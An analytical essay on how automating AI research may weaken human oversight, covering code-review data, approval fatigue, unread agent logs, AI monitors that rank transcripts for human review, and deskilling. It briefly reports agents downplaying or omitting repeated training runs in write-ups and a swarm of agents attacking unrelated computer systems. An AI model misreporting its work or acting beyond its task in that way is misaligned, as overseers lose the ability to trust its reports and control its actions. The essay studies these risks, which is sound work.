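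Suppose a company's work needs 100 hours of careful checking a week. The staff have the time and knowledge for 80 hours but do only 60, which leaves a gap of 40. The company then brings in agents, which produce so much that the work needs 300 hours of checking. Better tools raise the staff's capacity to the equivalent of 200 hours, and they do 120. They now do twice as much checking as before, but the gap has grown from 40 hours to 180.

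Chan and colleagues list ways in which automation could move each quantity in either direction.

| | Automation narrows the gap if | Automation widens the gap if |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight needed | agents make fewer mistakes than people | agents make more mistakes, produce more work to check, or speed up progress so that each decision matters more |
| Capacity for oversight | agents free researchers' time, leave detailed logs and help to build better monitoring tools | companies employ fewer researchers, the remaining ones lose touch with the code, or the results become too hard to understand |
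| Oversight achieved | companies monitor agents continuously | people give agents instructions without supervising them, or get careless under time pressure |

Agents that write routine code give researchers more time for checking, but researchers may spend that time making models more capable, which increases the need for oversight.

Chan and colleagues propose that companies measure these effects to find out which are larger. For example, software could record how much time researchers spend reviewing what AI produces. A company could also sample AI-made work and compare how many defects later turned up in the work people had reviewed closely and in the rest.

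The time records would probably leave out oversight that happens by accident. An hour spent fixing a colleague's script would count as debugging, even if the helper learned more about the project than its official reviewer did. A company could therefore record more oversight while its staff knew less about one another's work.

### Comments on other people's code

Programmers also learn about each other's work by reviewing it. On GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, a contributor submits changes as a pull request. Other people can comment on particular lines before the project merges the changes into its shared code.

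*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI software in the open. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. The organisations merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter. Over the whole period, the amount of code submitted by a typical regular contributor nearly tripled.

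Bodkin and colleagues put 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter into a separate group, because such accounts rely on some kind of automation. They divided the other pull requests by whether an AI tool had left a trace in them. They counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

| Merged pull requests | Share reviewed by a person | Human comments per thousand lines reviewed |
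|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, ordinary accounts | 77% | 4.0 |
| June 2026, ordinary accounts, no trace of AI | 79% | 1.8 (46% of the early-2024 rate) |
| June 2026, ordinary accounts, traces of AI | 71% | 1.4 (36% of the early-2024 rate) |
| Early 2024, high-volume accounts | 49% | 1.8 |
| June 2026, high-volume accounts | 20% | 0.8 |

People still review most pull requests from ordinary accounts, but they leave far fewer comments relative to the length of the pull requests. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers are paying less attention.

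Much of the fall comes from longer pull requests. Going by the study's monthly figures, the average reviewed pull request with no trace of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. Those with traces of AI averaged about 770 lines and also received 1.1 comments. A reviewer who makes the same number of comments on a longer text has probably read each line less carefully, unless the extra lines needed less care. Some may have, because the study also counts automatically generated files, which few people would read line by line.

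The lack of a comment is also weak evidence that nobody read the code. Someone may read good code closely and find nothing to say, or automated reviewers, whose comments the study leaves out, may have already pointed out the obvious faults.

The comparison between AI-assisted and other code is less reliable than the comparison over time. Some AI tools leave no trace, so the 17% of pull requests with a trace in the second quarter of 2026 is a minimum, and the other group must include some AI-written code. This may partly explain why the two groups' comment rates came to look similar. The difference in their review rates also disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight each project by its number of core contributors instead of pull requests.

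New projects entered the sample during the study, which affects the results for high-volume accounts most. Among the 332 code repositories active in every quarter, people reviewed 44% of those accounts' pull requests in June 2026, not much less than in early 2024. The new projects have less effect on the fall in comments. In the same repositories, the comment rate fell to 52% of its early level for code with no trace of AI and to 36% for code with traces.

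Frontier developers keep most of their code private, and their reviewers may behave differently from those on open projects. Bodkin and colleagues know of no frontier developer that publishes figures on how well its staff understand what agents produce. This is one reason they propose auditing that understanding.

### Approving work without reading it

Daniel Selsam, who has been at OpenAI for almost five years, writes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that human researchers "are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by models. In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, Selsam adds that researchers increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world", and admits to barely looking at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the Astra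 model to read what the first one produced. roon estimates that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

Two outspoken people may not be typical, and Selsam was arguing that AI is dangerous, so an alarming example suited the purpose. But Anthropic seems to be moving in the same direction. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, published a scale of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on its third step. Bodkin and colleagues describe that step as one where automatic reviews check the code and people intervene only when something looks wrong.

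Anthropic also found that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all this without understanding the result.

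*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why a user's approval of an AI agent's actions is often a weak safeguard. The user wants the agent to finish the job but is also supposed to check that it does so safely. Because the agent keeps asking for permission, a user who has approved fifty harmless requests is unlikely to read the next one carefully. This problem is known as approval fatigue.

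Even an attentive user has trouble following an agent's work, because the agent produces plans, commands, results and messages faster than anyone can read them. A user who has lost track of the whole can't easily judge whether one step is safe, so users look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also argue that long use of AI weakens the skills needed to check its work.

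Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train agents on how users respond to them. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write smooth, simple summaries, which give users even less reason to look closely. They present this as a risk and don't claim to have measured it. Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from other kinds of work, such as essay writing.

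Unlike the user who clicks "approve", the colleague who helps with a crashing program has to understand some of the work to do the job. The same is true of the pharmacist who mixes a drug by hand.

### Records that nobody has time to read

Agents leave detailed logs, which is a serious objection to premise 5. A colleague who helped with a script last spring may have forgotten it or left the company, but an investigator could still search an agent's transcript a year later.

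In Epoch AI's test, Claude Fable 5 played down its repeated training runs in its write-up, but its notes showed them. Human researchers sometimes rerun experiments in the same way and may leave no notes.

The notes helped because someone read them. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much people could read if a company ran 10,000 automated researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens per second. Together they would write

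10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 ≈ 1 trillion tokens a day

since a day has 86,400 seconds. A thousand people who did nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, would get through about 100 million words a day on average. The agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of agents grew in line with the world's computing power, the ratio would reach about a million by 2030.

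Lermen's figure may be too large, because it assumes a high speed and agents often have to wait for experiments. But even if it is a hundred times too large, people could read only about 1% of the output. They don't need to read everything, just as managers never needed to know every thought an engineer had, but something has to choose which 1% they read.

Anthropic uses AI monitors to choose which of its agents' work people review. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the oversight of its agents as one of three things the public should be able to track. IT之家 reports figures for two of the monitors. One checks agents' actions before they take effect, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. The other examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. People review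 the 50 or so with the highest priority.

A person reviews one of every 2,000 transcripts that the monitor flags. That may be enough if most of the flags are trivial, and in their ordinary work staff also see some of what agents do. But which transcripts the reviewers see depends almost entirely on how well the system ranks them. Suppose that 40 of the 100,000 would worry a reviewer. If the ranking puts all 40 in the top 50, the reviewers see every one. If it does no better than chance, they see about one a year. A good monitor will be much closer to the first case, but no one can tell from the number of reviews whether it is.

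The ranking also depends on whether monitors can follow what agents are doing. Many monitors read an agent's written reasoning, which Lermen warns doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers are developing models that do some of their reasoning without words. An automated researcher might adopt this approach for efficiency and make its successors harder to monitor.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools and fuller logs are necessary but doubt they will be enough. People rarely study explanations in detail, and a wrong explanation can make them trust a wrong answer more. A clearer display also doesn't help a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't know the subject.

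### Can an automated reviewer replace a human one?

At Anthropic, an automated reviewer based on Claude now checks proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before anyone merges them. Anthropic tested the idea on past failures of claude.ai, its website for users, and estimated that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible before they reached the site. Some of the company's best engineers had written the code and missed those bugs, so the reviewer can evidently catch bugs that skilled people miss.

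This is good evidence for adding an automated reviewer, but much weaker evidence for removing the human one. Suppose engineers introduce 100 serious bugs and catch 70 of them, and the other 30 cause incidents. An automated reviewer that finds a third of those 30 raises the total caught to 80. To know how many it would catch without the engineers, we would also need to know how many of the 70 it would find. We can't learn that from a study of incidents, because those 70 bugs never caused any.

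The engineers and the automated reviewer also read code differently, which helped them catch each other's mistakes. If Claude writes the code and another copy of Claude reviews it, both may overlook the same problem. A company might regain some of that independence by using another developer's model as the reviewer, though models trained on similar text may still miss some of the same problems.

The witness in premise 3 matters because, besides noticing bugs, that person may realise what a project is for and object to it. A company could instruct an automated reviewer to check every change for suspicious purposes as well as faulty code. The reviewer might well find more than a colleague who happens to help with one script.

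An automated reviewer's findings go to whoever runs it. If the managers who ordered a project also control the reviewer, they can change its instructions or ignore its warnings without anyone else knowing. A colleague who learned about the project during an office hour, only because a program had crashed, could mention it at lunch, raise it with a director or report it to a regulator, though many people would do none of these. A company could send the reviewer's findings to an outside inspector, but its managers would have to decide to do so.

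## Whether the people who remain keep their skills

Engineers judge an agent's work using skills they gained mostly by doing similar work by hand. If agents now do that work, the engineers' skills may fade and newcomers may never gain them. People who can no longer judge what an agent produces can't reliably report problems with it, and if they can't carry on without the agent, refusing to work would do little to slow development.

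### The hardest cases and the least practice

Psychologists described this problem long before AI could write code. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at factories and power networks, where designers often saw the human operator as unreliable and tried to automate as much of the operator's work as they could. The operator kept the remaining tasks, usually watching the automatic controls and taking over when they failed. A takeover tends to come when something has already gone wrong, so it requires more skill than routine operation, even though the operator has had less practice.

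Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator adjusts a process with a few smooth actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then can't tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through use, and people who learn it in a classroom remember little of it. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone called in to deal with an alarm has no time for that.

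Watching is also difficult, because even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a screen on which very little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also odd to ask the operator to check a computer's decisions if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator.

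The first supervisors of automated plants had learned to run them by hand. Bainbridge warned that they were "riding on their skills", skills that later operators would lack. AI development is at a similar stage in 2026, since nearly everyone who supervises coding agents learned to program before agents existed. If they supervise well, that is weak evidence that their successors will too.

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general ways of solving problems. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

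She also pointed out that a takeover matters less if people can shut the process down. Engineers can stop a training run and resume it later from a checkpoint, which isn't possible with an aircraft in flight. They don't need a pilot's reflexes, but they do need to understand what went wrong before they restart.

### Learning with an assistant

People can lack a skill because they never learned it or because they have lost it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on learning with 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

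The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin call 17%, though it is closer to 15%. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the AI group would rank below about 77% of the other group. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished the second task and four people without AI did not. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

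Scores in the AI group varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted in the result | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check the code or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
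| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the higher scorers may have been keener learners. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial didn't measure what either group remembered a month later. The trial used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because their users don't have to think as hard about what to ask. The finding runs against the commercial interest of Tamkin's employer, Anthropic, which sells a coding agent.

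Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that practice styles differ between cohorts of learners in a way consistent with AI use, but its tests don't establish that AI caused the shift. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, most participants thought that learning through AI tended to be shallower. One expected never to program as well as "someone who grew up without artificial intelligence". In 12 of the 13 accounts, AI had taken over questions about how to implement something or which library to use. Participants still asked senior colleagues about a project's conventions and overall design, which are closer to what Collins calls collective knowledge. But a senior developer who never hears the simple questions may not find out that a junior one has misunderstood something basic.

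AI can also help people learn. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described taking on work that was previously beyond their reach. Developers said they had picked up new skills and had written down tacit standards and background for AI to follow, which new colleagues could also read. These are self-reports, though, and someone who uses AI to produce working code in an unfamiliar language may overestimate how well they could do it without AI.

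### Doctors who work without the AI

The best evidence on losing an established skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres switched it on for some days and off for others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

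These doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, so they are very unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they came to rely on the system and concentrated less without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter to the journal, interprets the result more favourably. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and focus on other parts. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is off or wrong.

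AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, so they did almost twice as many examinations as before. In the same months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, which was also below their earlier rate of 28.4% without AI. A different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain both figures. The fall persisted when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything, and in their reply to the letters they described the study as a way to generate hypotheses.

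A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
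|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. A small loss could go undetected in a trial of this size, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, however, the result seems to rule out a fall as large as the one in Poland. Their odds of finding a polyp were between 0.76 and 1.12 times their earlier level (95% confidence interval), whereas the odds of finding an adenoma in the Polish study fell to 0.69 times their earlier level. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths.

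Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both findings could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be a lapse of attention that goes away when people get used to working without AI again. A Japanese study makes this less likely. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and found no decline in the rooms without it. However, the doctors could have improved for other reasons over that time, which could have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this kind of skill loss only in the Polish study.

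Researchers cite aviation on both sides of this question. Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. In a letter, van de Sande and colleagues mention autopilot, along with calculators, as a tool that people learned to trust while managing the change in their skills. Both could be true if airlines make pilots practise the skills they would otherwise forget by relying on autopilot.

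The case that newcomers will fail to learn skills is therefore stronger than the case that experienced researchers will lose them. An experienced AI researcher who spends a year supervising agents may get slower and less attentive but probably won't forget how training works. Someone who joins the field now and only ever supervises agents may never learn it.

### The Fogbank case

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its members forgets anything. Suppose that 100 people in an organisation have a skill, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and no newcomer learns it. After five years 59 are left, and after ten years 35.

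The United States made Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads, in the 1980s, and in the early 1990s decided to end production and dismantle the factory. It later needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that trouble with Fogbank cost $69 million and delayed the work by at least a year. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was not ready until September 2008.

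The audit office and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the warheads, disagreed about the cause. The auditors said the agency no longer knew how to make Fogbank because few written records existed and almost all the experts had retired or left. The agency denied this in a reply reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency said anyone who restarts a complex process from scratch should expect problems, but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made the job harder.

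The auditors also blamed poor management. The agency knew it lacked the knowledge, the experts and the factory, and it had a sensible plan to build the new factory early, practise in a small pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. But the factory started up about a year late, partly because of an unrealistic schedule and disagreements over safety guidelines. The agency also didn't use the pilot plant as planned, and it left the substitute until late. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concluded that the report showed terrible management rather than a shortage of expertise.

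The late factory could account for a one-year delay on its own. Still, an agency with its old staff would have needed a pilot plant much less, so the loss of skill made the agency less able to absorb bad management. The loss was temporary, as the agency was producing Fogbank again by spring 2008 and said the new material was at least as good as the old. The $69 million was about 3% of the $2.1 billion it spent refurbishing warheads between 2003 and 2008. MacKenzie and Spinardi predict this sort of reinvention in their uninvention argument, but on a far larger scale and after a much longer break.

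### Training designers who cannot test

The American weapons laboratories face a slower version of the problem. Since the United States ended underground nuclear testing in 1992, they have had to train designers who never see one of their designs explode. Buffett (2013) reports in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* that earlier designers carried out an average of six test explosions while developing each new model, and that the laboratories replaced old designs every 15 to 20 years. A designer could therefore take part in the whole process and learn from older colleagues.

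The laboratories now look after existing warheads instead. Congress paid for powerful computers and large experimental facilities, partly in the hope that these would keep scientists sharp enough to return to design work if the country needed them. Buffett doubted this was enough, and concluded that neither the working environment at the Livermore laboratory nor its system for storing data encouraged people to pass on tacit knowledge. Buffett, an Air Force nurse, wrote the paper as a student research report, so it carries less weight than an account from inside the laboratories. Others think better technology has let the laboratories pass on enough of the knowledge. The dispute is hard to settle without tests, which used to show whether a designer's judgement was good.

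Buffett's example of nuclear power in Germany is closer to the problem of overseeing AI. When Germany decided to phase out its reactors, far fewer students chose to study nuclear science. The country's radiation protection office was already short of experts but remained responsible for safety until the last plant closed. A skill can look like a bad career choice years before society can safely do without it. Young engineers who expect AI to take over kernel writing or debugging have a similar reason not to learn these skills, even if somebody will still need to check the AI's work for years.

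### Fewer people who want to work unaided

AI has already changed how programmers prefer to work. METR (2026) tried to measure how much it speeds up experienced open-source developers by paying them to do a randomly chosen share of their tasks without it. A similar earlier study had worked, but by February 2026 METR considered its new data unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without it.

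METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. But Shen and Tamkin met the same reluctance. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot, despite clearer warnings. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant with the opposite problem, where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching to manual control.

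Developers who are reluctant to work without AI may still be able to. One of METR's developers compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and a person who takes an Uber can usually still walk. But this reluctance does mean that few people will practise unless their employer makes them. Practice need not reduce output much. If AI makes an engineer four times as productive, spending one working day in twenty without it reduces the engineer's output by about 4%. Even if AI made the engineer a hundred times as productive, the loss couldn't exceed 5%. A company that competes on speed may refuse to give up even that much, since the benefit comes only when something goes wrong.

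Lost skill also makes switching agents off more disruptive. Suppose a company suspects its best model of sabotaging code and wants staff to work without it during an investigation. If staff can do a quarter of the usual work unaided, the company slows down, but if they can do only a fiftieth, it nearly stops, and managers will want much stronger evidence before they begin the investigation. OpenAI's two-week pause in July 2026 was easier to order because it affected only one kind of training and let other work continue.

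Companies may also hire fewer beginners. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a "skill pipeline problem" in software, in which AI reduces demand for junior developers and those who still get jobs learn less. The paper cites a ten-week experiment with 32 undergraduates in which those who relied more on AI learned less. The effect on senior staff would take years to appear, because a junior developer who learned badly in 2025 would not normally do senior work until 2030 to 2035. A company that wanted more experts by then would have to wait years to train them, much as a weapons laboratory needs up to ten years to train a full designer.

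This argument is about software companies in general and doesn't show that frontier developers have cut junior jobs. Frontier developers can also afford to hire people trained elsewhere. This works as long as universities and smaller firms keep training people, but those employers use AI too, and few have enough chips to let people practise on large training runs. If AI can do senior engineers' work by 2030, a shortage of senior engineers won't hold up development, but fewer people would be able to tell whether the AI had done the work properly.

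### Why nobody misses assembly language

Programmers used to write in assembly language, which spells out a chip's operations one at a time. Compilers now do this for them. Most programmers couldn't write a useful program in assembly, but software hasn't obviously suffered. If AI becomes as dependable as a compiler, losing today's engineering skills might matter just as little.

People came to trust compilers under favourable conditions. A programming language has a definition, so anyone can test whether a compiler has translated a program correctly. Many people use the same compiler, so someone usually finds and reports a bug before long. A few specialists, including those who build compilers and tune kernels, can still read assembly. Bainbridge adds that automatic systems should "fail obviously", since people can't correct a fault that the system hides, and that people need either enough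 time to respond or a safe way to stop.

An agent that writes kernels could meet most of these conditions, because engineers can easily check its work. If nobody at a company could still tune a kernel by hand, the company would lose some of the delay that scarce kernel engineers used to cause, but probably not much of its ability to notice danger.

Agents that do research are much further from meeting these conditions. No definition settles whether an experiment was worth running or whether a surprising result is real. The agents in Epoch AI's test left their repeated training runs out of their write-ups or barely mentioned them, which made the failure hard to notice. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a good record with one model is limited evidence about the next. To know whether research agents had become reliable enough for people to stop practising, a company would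 need staff who could still recognise a bad experiment.

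## Whether the brake was worth having, and what could replace it

A shortage of engineers who can rescue a failing training run delays companies that want to test safer training methods as well as those that want more powerful models. So people who worry about AI may have reasons to welcome the end of the shortage. Others may miss the shortage because it slowed development and kept many people informed.

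### What the shortage costs

The shortage of experts slows safety research along with other AI research, so ending it could help safety research too. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", where alignment means getting a model to act as people intend. If so, safety researchers could get the same help as other AI researchers.

The shortage of experts has slowed both safety research and work on models' abilities, but safety research may benefit less when the shortage ends. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, partly since models can hide misbehaviour. If agents made work on abilities six times as fast and safety work three times as fast, only half as much safety work as before would get done for each advance in ability.

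Faster research could also bring defences first. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that predicts when someone might attack with biological weapons. If such forecasting is easier to automate than help with making the weapons, it would come first. Companies can also influence the balance by moving staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 Anthropic staff are moving to safety work.

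Slowing AI development also delays its benefits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he calls for slower development. These views are compatible. Suppose advanced AI would bring the same benefit every year for a century, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. A year's delay then loses about 1% of the total benefit, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. Someone who gives extra weight to patients who would die waiting will want a larger reduction. Nobody knows whether the shortage of engineers has lowered the chance of catastrophe at all.

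Scarce skill also favours rich companies, which can outbid universities and small firms for it. Agents that can run a large cluster could help universities and small firms catch up, but agents are expensive too. A researcher who uses $7,000 worth of AI a day, as one in ten at OpenAI did in August 2026, would use about $1.75 million in a year of 250 working days. Automation may therefore replace an advantage in skill with an advantage in money and chips.

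The experts were also an unreliable check, and no one could hold them to account for how they used their power. Most of those who had doubts kept working, and OpenAI's staff used their greatest leverage against the board that supervised the company. Defenders of the brake can reply that a weak check still has some value if nothing better replaces it.

### What the shortage provided

Governments and other institutions may need years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and Chan and colleagues doubt that they will speed up just because AI research does. Workers who lose their jobs need time to retrain, and officials in a hurry may write rules that are too broad or that nobody can enforce. Chan and colleagues accept, though, that rapid progress could push governments to act.

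Extra time helps only if someone uses it. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. In his view, studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If he is right, much of the delay from the shortage of experts came when alignment researchers had the least use for it, and the shortage is ending just as extra time would help them most. Legislators could still have used the time in 2023, though.

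The shortage also meant that a company needed many skilled people, who then knew something about its work. That created a risk, because anyone who understands a secret project can take its secrets elsewhere, as Fuchs did at Los Alamos. How well these people check the company also depends on who they are. A hundred engineers who share their employer's aims and own its shares may be a weaker check than ten engineers and one outside inspector. A designed safeguard can include such an inspector, which scarcity could never provide.

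### Slowing down on purpose

In 2026, several people proposed ways to deliberately slow AI development, which they call pacing. In a September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for pacing. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

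Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines possible legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

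Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of these measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The table shows those estimates, which are the middle of a wide range of possibilities.

| Waiting period for every new model | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
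|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same method, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the delay, so the training run can presumably start with better methods. A waiting period has more effect because it repeatedly interrupts the process in which each model helps build the next.

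*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had already set out four options for the American government. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A milder rule would reserve perhaps 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so they would gain little by passing off other work as safety research.

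Alternatively, companies could wait some time, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. The last option is a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors. Lifland and colleagues give the example of keeping existential risk from a company below 1% a month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99^12), so the exact limit would matter a great deal. They consider this option ideal if assessors do it well, but also the most vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

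Unlike a shortage of engineers, all these rules need definitions. Lorica (2026), who is cautious about new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether a ban on self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, and who would decide that a model is safe enough to help build its successor. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try pacing at some point but says no one yet knows what it means in practice.

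Competition also makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic has argued that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. A shortage of skilled people slows competitors without any agreement, though not all equally.

Estimates of how much time is needed differ too. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, more than the United States could spare without a deal with China, and wants a pause as soon as possible. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States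 can slow somewhat and stay ahead of China, because its main advantage is about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a few months' lead in research. That argument works only if the United States keeps its advantage in chips, and it is weaker for a pause of many years.

### How a limit can leak

When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026 after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other classes, enough to offset about 85% of the fall.

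These percentages also show roughly how large each class was. If Astra-class models used *A* units of computing power before the restriction and the others used *O*, then

0.172 × O ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so *O* was about 2.9 times *A*. Out of every 100 units, Astra-class models went from about 25 to 10 and the others from about 75 to 87. The total fell by only 2% to 3%.

The restriction may still have served its purpose. OpenAI introduced it to make work on Astra more secure, and training a less dangerous model instead may well be safer. But a restriction like this does little to slow a company's research as a whole. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that this was the result in a company "that wanted it to work". A company that resented the rule might find more ways around it.

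A broader restriction had a larger effect. After the July incident in its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter limits. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. Researchers can switch to another model more easily than do without a service that all the models use.

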